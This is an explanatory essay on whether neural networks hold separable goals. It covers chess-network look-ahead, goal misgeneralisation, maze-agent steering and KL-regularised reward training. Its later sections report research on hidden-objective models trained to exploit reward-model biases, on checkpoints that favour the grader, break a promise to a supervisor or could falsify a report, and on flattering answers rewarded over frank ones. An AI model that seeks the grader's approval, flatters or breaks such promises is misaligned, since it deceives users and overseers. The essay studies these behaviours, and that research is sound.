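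Whether any of this is an algorithm is still disputed. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the findings of Jenner and colleagues differently and rejects the conclusion that the network has learned a form of reasoning. Cruz admits being unable to tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned thousands of patterns several moves long might also store information about where the third move lands. The interventions do establish that information about later moves influences the first move, which is enough reason to ask how much control that information has.

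### Winning moves that the output drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which they revised in 2026. They extended the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. They took T82's activations after a given layer, switched off what the later layers would add, kept the usual rescaling steps, and fed the result to the policy output. This gave them a complete policy for every layer.

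When these policies played one another, the policy from the network's input, before any layer, had an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 by layer 5, 1082 by layer 10 and 1670 by the second-to-last layer, and the full network reached 2268.

Progress on individual puzzles was less steady. In many, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also kept only puzzles in which the full network could follow the winning line after the first move, meaning that it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played.

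The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The line ended in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those were mates in two.

A middle layer could have found some of these moves by luck. The correct first move was a check in 76.9% of the puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, so a weak policy that favours checks and captures will sometimes choose it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests for look-ahead. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and the same attention connection had an unusually large effect. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

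Those tests show that look-ahead is present, but not that it produced the middle layer's answer. To check, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first. Cutting the one attention connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%. Cutting both the one connection and its match in a second head did so in 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often look-ahead was necessary, because the information can take other paths. Look-ahead was necessary for many of the forgotten solutions, but the experiment does not show how many others came from simpler heuristics.

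The network usually drops the correct move very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, that move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it.

### Steering the network away from safe play

The quiet replacement moves suggested that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which give scores for things like king safety and threats. For each layer they computed

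Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)]

where p(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives move m, and c is the score for one concept. A layer with a high Δc for the safety of the player's own king tends to choose moves that improve it. Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

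They then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. For each concept, they found the direction in the network's activations that most increases the preference for it, and moved the activations along that direction or against it:

h′ = h + α · L · v

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, L is the typical length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. The best setting, α = −0.5 at the second-to-last layer, reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats.

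The researchers chose this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With it, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. They then applied the setting to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out 53 that also appeared in the general set, and recovered 71.7% of the rest. Random directions had much smaller effects on the general set.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the forgetting. But steering did more than recover forgotten answers. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Making the network more aggressive helps with puzzles generally, because their solutions are often checks, captures or sacrifices.

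Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety concepts were just markers for such moves. Concepts that marked them more strongly tended to recover more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45, but reducing concern with the opponent's threats recovered more than expected from this correlation. The researchers have not identified the mechanism that implements the preference.

Four Leela networks besides T82 also forget puzzles. The BT4 study describes a position in which the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects a pawn near the player's own king, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They traced the low initial probability to an overestimate of defensive needs.

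The late layers are still very useful overall. Removing the last one lowers T82's rating by about 600 Elo points, and the second-to-last layer ranks the correct move first in only 76.7% of the puzzles the full network solves. Caution is a good rule in most positions, but the network also applies it in some positions where caution loses the win.

### An accurate evaluator that does not choose the move

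In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So the network chooses the wrong move even though it contains an evaluator that can distinguish the two moves and, in many cases, a working look-ahead.

The researchers got the 97.0% figure by playing each move and running the network again on the resulting position. Without search, the network runs only once, on the original position, where its value output doesn't indicate the win. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the network has already rated the winning move as better when it picks another.

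| Position in forgotten puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| After the correct move | 75.6% | – | – |

Before the move, the value output is consistent with the policy. If the network played according to its own probabilities, its expected result would be

V(now) = Σ p(m) · V(after m)

with every value taken from the same player's side. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for the probability of winning and got 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move supplied more than half of that: it had a probability of 16.9% and a 75.7% chance of winning afterwards, which contributes 12.8 percentage points. The value output was predicting the result of play by a policy that usually misses the win.

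The two outputs can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value output predicts a loss.

These findings weaken the case for treating an accurate evaluator inside a network as the network's objective. When Leela plays without search, changing the weights used only by the value output would leave every move of the policy unchanged, just as deleting v would in the Sokoban network. The preference for safe play does change which move the network makes, but nobody has found a separate component that encodes it.

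### Whether search gives the evaluator control

One reply is that Leela's developers never meant the policy to play alone. The external search uses the value output to evaluate the position after each candidate move, so it makes the comparison that a single run of the network does not make.

Sandmann and colleagues tested how this affects forgotten puzzles by running the complete engine with different limits on the number of positions, or nodes, in its search. They also tried a version that took its policy from the second-to-last layer and left the value output unchanged.

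| Nodes searched | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, second-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

In this test, the engine only had to find the first move of each puzzle. With one node it plays the policy's top move, so the normal version fails every puzzle by definition. The reply is right for these positions, because with enough search the evaluator determines the engine's move almost every time.

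As in MuZero, the policy still affects how much search that takes, and the formula from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* can be used to estimate the delay. Suppose there are only two moves, and the search values the winning one 0.5 higher on its scale from −1 to 1. With the engine's default exploration constant of about 1.75, the winning move overtakes the other in visits after about 18 simulations if its initial probability is 16%, and after about 7 if it is 26%. These probabilities are close to the medians that the last and second-to-last layers, respectively, gave the correct move. If the winning move's advantage is only 0.1, it needs about 560 simulations when starting at 16% and 280 when starting at 26%.

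Running the self-play search on forgotten puzzles also showed that the training target did not cause the errors. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of cases, the second-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final output was. Positions like these were probably absent from training, so the network was applying a preference that had worked in other positions.

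As in MuZero, search helps only if the evaluator is accurate enough. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states the same condition for AlphaZero's training. The self-play search missed the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, mostly because the value output rated the position after the winning move as lost. The near-perfect results in the table may overstate the evaluator's accuracy, since Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the network could follow the winning line after its first move.

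Even on the reply's account, the network alone lacks this control. The developers supplied the search procedure, which tries each move, evaluates the result and chooses a move by comparing the evaluations. Training had not produced a reliable substitute for it inside T82. A model that acts without such a search has nothing to correct the override.

Sandmann and colleagues extend this point to language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Their training also explores many continuations, but it typically samples complete chains of reasoning and checks only the final answer. Leela's search can try an unlikely move once, evaluate it, and then return to it. A language model tries an unlikely step only as often as it samples that step, so training may have few chances to correct a preference that leads the model away from the right answer.

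## Whether a learned goal can be changed apart from the rest of the network

Steering made Leela's chess network less cautious, but the network still played to win. Changing what a system pursues is a stricter test of whether it has a separate goal component. In a passage quoted in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith says that if it does, the machinery around the goal slot should be "immediately and smoothly repurposed" when someone changes the slot's contents.

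### The replacement test

A system passes the test if it pursues the new goal as competently as the old one. The experimenter must change only one limited part of the system and give the system no practice at the new goal, because further training can give almost any network a new goal by adjusting weights everywhere.

| Behaviour after the change | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Pursues the new goal with its old skill | The changed part holds the goal |
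| Still pursues the old goal | Other parts hold the goal, or copies of it |
| Loses its skill | Goal and skill share machinery, or the skill never covered what the new goal needs |
| Pursues some new goals but not others | The goal is partly separate |

An edit can also redirect a system without changing its goal. A person who wants bread and hears that the bakery has moved will walk to the new address, still wanting bread. One way to rule this out is to try to give the system a different kind of goal, such as avoiding what it used to seek.

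In a harder version of the test, the system must combine two goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows one route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another route to the same big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat blends the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals first and then plans, it finds a new route to all three.

### Replacing a planner's objective

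The corridor planner passed the test because its map covered the whole corridor. A planner with a learned world model can fail even if the new objective is right, because the model may lack something the new goal requires.

*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained a world model on 200,000 moves in a grid of four rooms. Every recorded episode ended when the agent touched the goal square, so no recorded move started there. The model's predictions were otherwise excellent, and its internal states gave the agent's position almost exactly on every other square. On the goal square, they gave a position 10.5 squares away, so no imagined plan could appear to end at the goal, and the planner's success rate was zero. When the researchers let the agent that collected the data walk across the goal square, the success rate rose to 100%.

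In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested goal changes more systematically. They trained world models on recordings of four tasks, then had a planner use those models for eight new tasks in the same environments. The new tasks involved familiar positions and actions, but in combinations rare in the recordings. In one, an agent had to avoid a block, using a model trained on recordings of pushing it. The model performed poorly, although avoiding the block takes only ordinary movement.

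The researchers trace this to how the recordings were made. Experts heading for the old goal produced them, so each situation tends to appear with only one kind of action. If T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of reaching state s′ after action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes that action, the next state in the recordings follows

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

A model can fit recordings of an expert by predicting what the expert will do next and ignoring the action it receives. Suppose that in every recording, an arm 30 cm from the block moves 5 cm towards it. A model that always predicts a distance of 25 cm is then right every time. But a planner given the new goal of keeping the arm away will get the same prediction for moving closer and for moving back, so it has no basis for choosing. To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues changed the action while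 keeping the state fixed. The models they examined responded less to this change in the regions where the old goal most constrained the expert's behaviour.

They also trained simpler models on the true positions of objects, so the models did not have to interpret images. On new tasks that required only free movement, planning worked at least as well as on the original tasks. On tasks that required precise contact with objects, planning consistently got worse, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand.

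In a task with two rooms, the models predicted movements more accurately in the new version than in the original, but planning from images got worse. Some of these planners measure the distance to the goal in features that the world model learned, so what counted as close depended on the learned model, even though the instruction to get close to the goal stayed the same. Nam and colleagues suggest that those features may distort differences that matter for control.

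A new reward would probably be even harder for MuZero to handle, because it will often require an unfamiliar policy. He and colleagues found MuZero's model least reliable for such policies.

These planners have a goal component, because the experimenter can replace the objective and the search will use the new one. They failed because their knowledge was inadequate for pursuing it. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence of a separate goal, but failing it is ambiguous unless the experimenter can show that the system had the skills and knowledge the new goal required.

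### A skilled agent that misses the coin

An end-to-end network has no part labelled as its goal that could be replaced. Some agents keep their skills in a new environment but head for the wrong target, which is one reason to suspect that the goal is separable from the rest of the network anyway. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguishes it from a loss of skill.

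Their best-known example is the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. During training in the game CoinRun, the coin was always next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to ignore the coin, and more randomisation reduced this tendency further.

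An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

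*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and learned to do so by following an expert. The researchers then paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still steered capably around obstacles, but it followed the bot from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the penalties. This is goal misgeneralisation. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck, which is a loss of skill.

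These cases suggest that an agent's target and its skill are separate, because the skill survived when the target was wrong. But they were not replacement tests, because the experimenters changed only the environment and nothing inside the agent. The CoinRun agent might be a more elaborate version of the corridor policy, with hundreds of reflexes that each combine a jump with a movement to the right. It would then look skilled and misdirected without containing a target that someone could reset to "left". A better test would be to find an edit that sends the trained agent left and see whether it still clears the obstacles.

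Both definitions of goal misgeneralisation concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a system's behaviour if the behaviour can be seen as performing that task well, and they explicitly don't require the system to represent the goal internally. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ: that an agent was pursuing some reward function R, or that a "device" was following some fixed policy d. The probabilities of the path under the two explanations are

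p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where η is the prior weight on each reward function or policy. If the agent explanation fits better and the policy earns little reward, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's former position. It gave 6.7% to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation uses only the path, so it can't show whether the goal has its own place inside the network. Langosco and colleagues also state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

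### Redirecting a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 3.5 million weights and learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

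Whether the network reaches the cheese depends on the maze. The researchers predicted this from three distances with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Even after they accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, the network was more likely to reach it when it was closer in a straight line.

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that track the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 with activations from another maze, and looked at the network's most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but other features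 of the maze also influence them somewhat.

Next, they tried to send the network to places of their choosing. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made it walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are typical probabilities per step, not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at each step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time. With 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive after correcting a wrong turn.

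The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and they failed for some targets. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. The researchers infer that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the 11 channels.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The edits partly succeed at controlling where the network goes. They are weaker evidence that its goal can be replaced, because they seem to change where the network locates the cheese, not its tendency to go there. Similarly, editing the target-marking channels in the Sokoban network would leave it still pushing boxes onto targets.

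Another of their edits comes closer to changing the goal. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. But this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, and adding the vector did not make the network seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects. None of these edits gave the network a new kind of goal, such as keeping away from cheese.

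### Training a second goal over the first

If a network kept its goal in one place where it could be replaced, training it on a new goal might overwrite the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to the old goal. They trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent to reach a different object. They tested the resulting agents in mazes with two objects, using 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

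The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, considering that training had involved only one object at a time. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that an advantage of 1 means a 73% chance of being chosen. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

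Agents trained to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first object, even features that the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value it more, and learned to value the second object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences significantly. A planner given a new reward function is not affected by the old one in this way, because the old function no longer plays any part in scoring its plans.

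This is evidence against the simplest account, in which new training replaces the old goal with a new one in a separate component. Such a component could still exist, because it could hold a mixture of old and new values. The second-stage mazes in this analysis also contained only the new object, so training did not discourage the agents from valuing the old one.

### Agents that receive the goal as an input

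A goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an input, so developers can change the goal without editing the agent's weights or activations. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, write the policy as π(a | s, g), where a is the action, s the state and g the goal. Developers can train such an agent on old recordings by treating a state it later reached as the goal, so one recording can provide practice at reaching many goals.

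An agent that takes its goal as an input can pass the replacement test for the kinds of goal it trained on, but its designers arranged for this. They reserved an input for the goal and trained the network to act on whichever of many goals it received. The result therefore can't show that training would create a separate place for the goal without that arrangement. The input also holds only part of what drives the agent. The tendency to pursue whatever goal the input specifies is in the weights, and changing the input doesn't change that tendency.

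*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof extracts this model from the agent's policy and the goals it receives. Because it takes the goal as given, it doesn't settle whether an agent would develop a separate goal component of its own.

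Sakib and colleagues tested how much the content of the goal input matters by describing each goal by its exact distances from a set of landmarks, then distorting those distances. In a large maze with a simulated walking robot, the strongest distortion of long distances roughly reversed the order of faraway goals. Success fell by 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving the agent a better description of its own position raised success from 32% to 84% with the first algorithm.

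Each distorted description stayed the same throughout training, so the network could learn what it stood for. In these mazes, the goal input may therefore work largely as a label, with the knowledge of how to reach the goal stored elsewhere. If so, a new label would not give the network a usable new goal unless the network had learned to interpret it.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that receives one goal and no external reward. It learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each state and another list φ(s, a) for each combination of state and action. A critic scores actions by the product φ(s, a) · ψ(g), and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores. If φ(s, a) equals the average ψ of the states that follow, choosing actions this way is equivalent to maximising the discounted sum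 of

ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)

over future steps. Similarity to the goal thus acts as an internal reward. Since every list has length 1 as a vector, this reward ranges from −1 to 1.

The researchers tested this by editing the representations in a maze with four rooms. They set the representation of every state in one room to −ψ(g), which gave the room the lowest possible reward. The agent avoided that room in both training and later tests, and found other routes to the goal. In another experiment, they gave a patch of floor the goal's representation. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch and often detoured to it even when it went on to reach the real goal.

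This edit is closer to a successful replacement than the cheese edits, because the agent came to avoid something and could still navigate. But the designers had supplied the goal and built the critic to compare states with it. In this environment the policy is also a separate network trained on the critic's scores. The edit therefore probably affected behaviour through further training, as a change to Dreamer's reward model would, and the replacement test excludes such training.

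### Whether a designated objective avoids the problem

A planner that learns its objective from reward faces the same ambiguity as the CoinRun agent. If every coin in training lies next to the wall, a reward predictor can fit the data equally well by recognising the coin or the wall. If it recognised the wall, the planner would competently plan routes to the wall. There is little direct evidence on how often reward predictors in planners make this kind of error, but Langosco and colleagues examined a similar component in the CoinRun agent.

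The critic is a value function that guides the policy's training. The researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Although it was trained on the correct rewards, the critic had not learned to assign value to the coin. A reward predictor only has to recognise when the reward arrives, but in the training levels the agent was also beside the end wall at that moment, so the predictor could learn to rely on the wall instead.

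The critic and the policy had also learned different things. The researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stayed there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. The policy had been trained with the critic's estimates but did not use them to choose actions.

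A planner that chose its moves using this critic would probably have stopped at the wall. It would still have missed the coin, but researchers could have predicted the mistake by inspecting the critic. Inspecting the critic gives the wrong prediction for the actual agent. A learned designated objective can therefore misgeneralise, as a policy can, but the error is easier to find. It is also easier to correct if the world model and value estimates don't depend on the mistaken objective.

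Developers can avoid the confusion between coin and wall by writing the objective themselves, although the planner may still fail if it lacks a suitable world model, as Li and colleagues and Nam and colleagues found. If they train a reward predictor instead, moving the coin in some training levels should help it as it helped the policy, because reward then no longer always coincides with reaching the wall.

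## Language models trained against a separate reward model

Developers of language models usually keep the objective in a separate program from the model itself. During training, the language model writes answers and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a *reward model*, which is a network trained to imitate human preferences, or an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests on code. Gradient descent then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

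The reward model normally isn't used when people run the finished language model. Unless developers add a search that uses the reward model, changing it has no effect until they train the language model again.

### What the training aims for

A model trained only to raise its score can drift into strange text that exploits the scorer's mistakes. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

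Σ π(y)r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model outputs y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model outputs y, r(y) is the score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the divergence measure used for the hospital program. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective has the same form whether the scores come from human preferences or from automatic checks.

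To find the best distribution, set the derivative for each output to zero, with a constant λ to make the probabilities add up to 1:

r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output, which gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), so a high score counts for more when β is small. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short proof that no other distribution does as well. The same rule described a search that balances a score against a prior, but here training stores the result in the weights.

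Suppose a user asks whether an essay is ready to submit. The original model gives a frank answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20%. The reward model scores the frank answer 1 and the flattering answer 3. With β = 1, the frank answer's weight is 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and the flattering answer's is 0.2 × e³ = 4.02. Dividing each weight by their total, 6.19, gives new probabilities of 35% for the frank answer and 65% for the flattering one.

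| β | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 93.2% |

At β = 1, the mixture in the table scores 1.82 on the objective. The original model scores 1.40, and a model that always flatters scores 1.39, because the penalty cancels out its higher reward.

### Matching the distribution without the reward function

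*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π*. With β written out, the objective equals

β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the language model, and the second depends only on the probabilities it gives to outputs. Two networks with the same probabilities therefore do equally well, even if one calculates the reward internally and the other has only stored the probabilities.

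In the essay example, a network needs just one number for this prompt, the log odds of flattering (0.61). Scores of 101 and 103 would have produced the same number, and so would scores of 2 and 6 with β = 2, so nobody could work out the reward function from the trained model alone.

With the original model and β, one can recover the difference between the two scores:

log(0.649/0.2) − log(0.351/0.8) = 2

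The change in the model's probabilities therefore carries information about the reward, but the reward is still not a component of the network. If the developers reversed the two scores, the ideal share of flattering answers would fall to 3.3%, but the trained model would still give flattering answers 65% of the time, just as the old corridor policy kept stepping right.

A real language model has to answer far more prompts than it could store in a table. Working out which answers the reward model would score highly might be an efficient way to handle new prompts. This is mathematically possible but not necessary, so researchers have to test whether language models represent their reward model.

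### A model trained to exploit reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model that acts on beliefs about its reward model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and held back the rest for testing.

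The model also exploited biases it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Separately rewarded habits would not produce this behaviour, so the model had learned a more general connection between its knowledge of what reward models favour and what it wrote.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three of them discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not discover the objective.

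The generalisation to new biases is behavioural evidence of a common objective. The autoencoders gave some internal evidence by helping auditors find features related to reward-model biases. But finding these features doesn't show that the objective could be replaced and the model would then competently pursue another one. The researchers also deliberately trained the model to have this objective, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

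### Whether ordinary training makes models follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from a real training run. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

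Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that follows the developers' intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents described what people and graders prefer, but not how AI models respond.

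The measure of reward-seeking is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. If f appears in 70% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second copy's, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers needed the second preference because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and change its style to help them.

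The method was checked on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other tests it worked for two of the versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The unmodified model had already favoured the grader, which may explain this.

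The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

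The promise test also measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. This time, the documents described one authority that rewards finishing the task at any cost and another that demands honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
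|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so most of the effect came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late checkpoint.

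Højmark and colleagues found two explanations for the trend inadequate: that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and that they had more chances to recall them because they reason for longer. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. On one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

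The trend may not hold for every model. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably makes a model seek reward, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the models and their training differ.

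These experiments resemble the replacement test, since the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader would reward, and the model used its existing skills to produce it. But they made the change by further training, which for o3 could alter any of its weights. They also left the model's tendency to seek a high score in place, so it could be pursuing the same goal with new information, like the person who learns that the bakery has moved. The results are good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but they don't show that the network has a separate component for its goal.

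### Why reward-seeking might spread

A grader that checks only the final answer doesn't directly reward thinking about the grader. Such thinking can still become more common if the answers that follow it tend to score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this kind of side effect *trait hitchhiking* and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

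change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures the trait, w is the factor by which selection multiplies each variant, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of z and w tend to occur together.

In the essay example, suppose every flattering answer contains an emoji and no frank answer does. The factors are e³, or 20.1, for flattering answers and e¹, or 2.7, for frank ones. They average 6.19 under the original model, and their covariance with the presence of an emoji is 2.78. The share of answers with an emoji therefore rises by 2.78/6.19, or 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%, even if emojis don't affect the reward. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained by reinforcement learning.

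Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can help on all tasks, unlike a trick that earns reward on only one kind of coding task.

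The earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same prediction. *Physics of RL* also acknowledges the opposite extreme, in which a network memorises a good action for every training environment and earns high reward without any concept of reward. Varied training makes memorising harder, but a network could also learn general skills unrelated to graders, such as arithmetic, which a commenter on the post noted is also useful in many environments.

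Like the toy model, Trait Selection Decomposition concerns how often a trait appears, not whether the trait has a component of its own.

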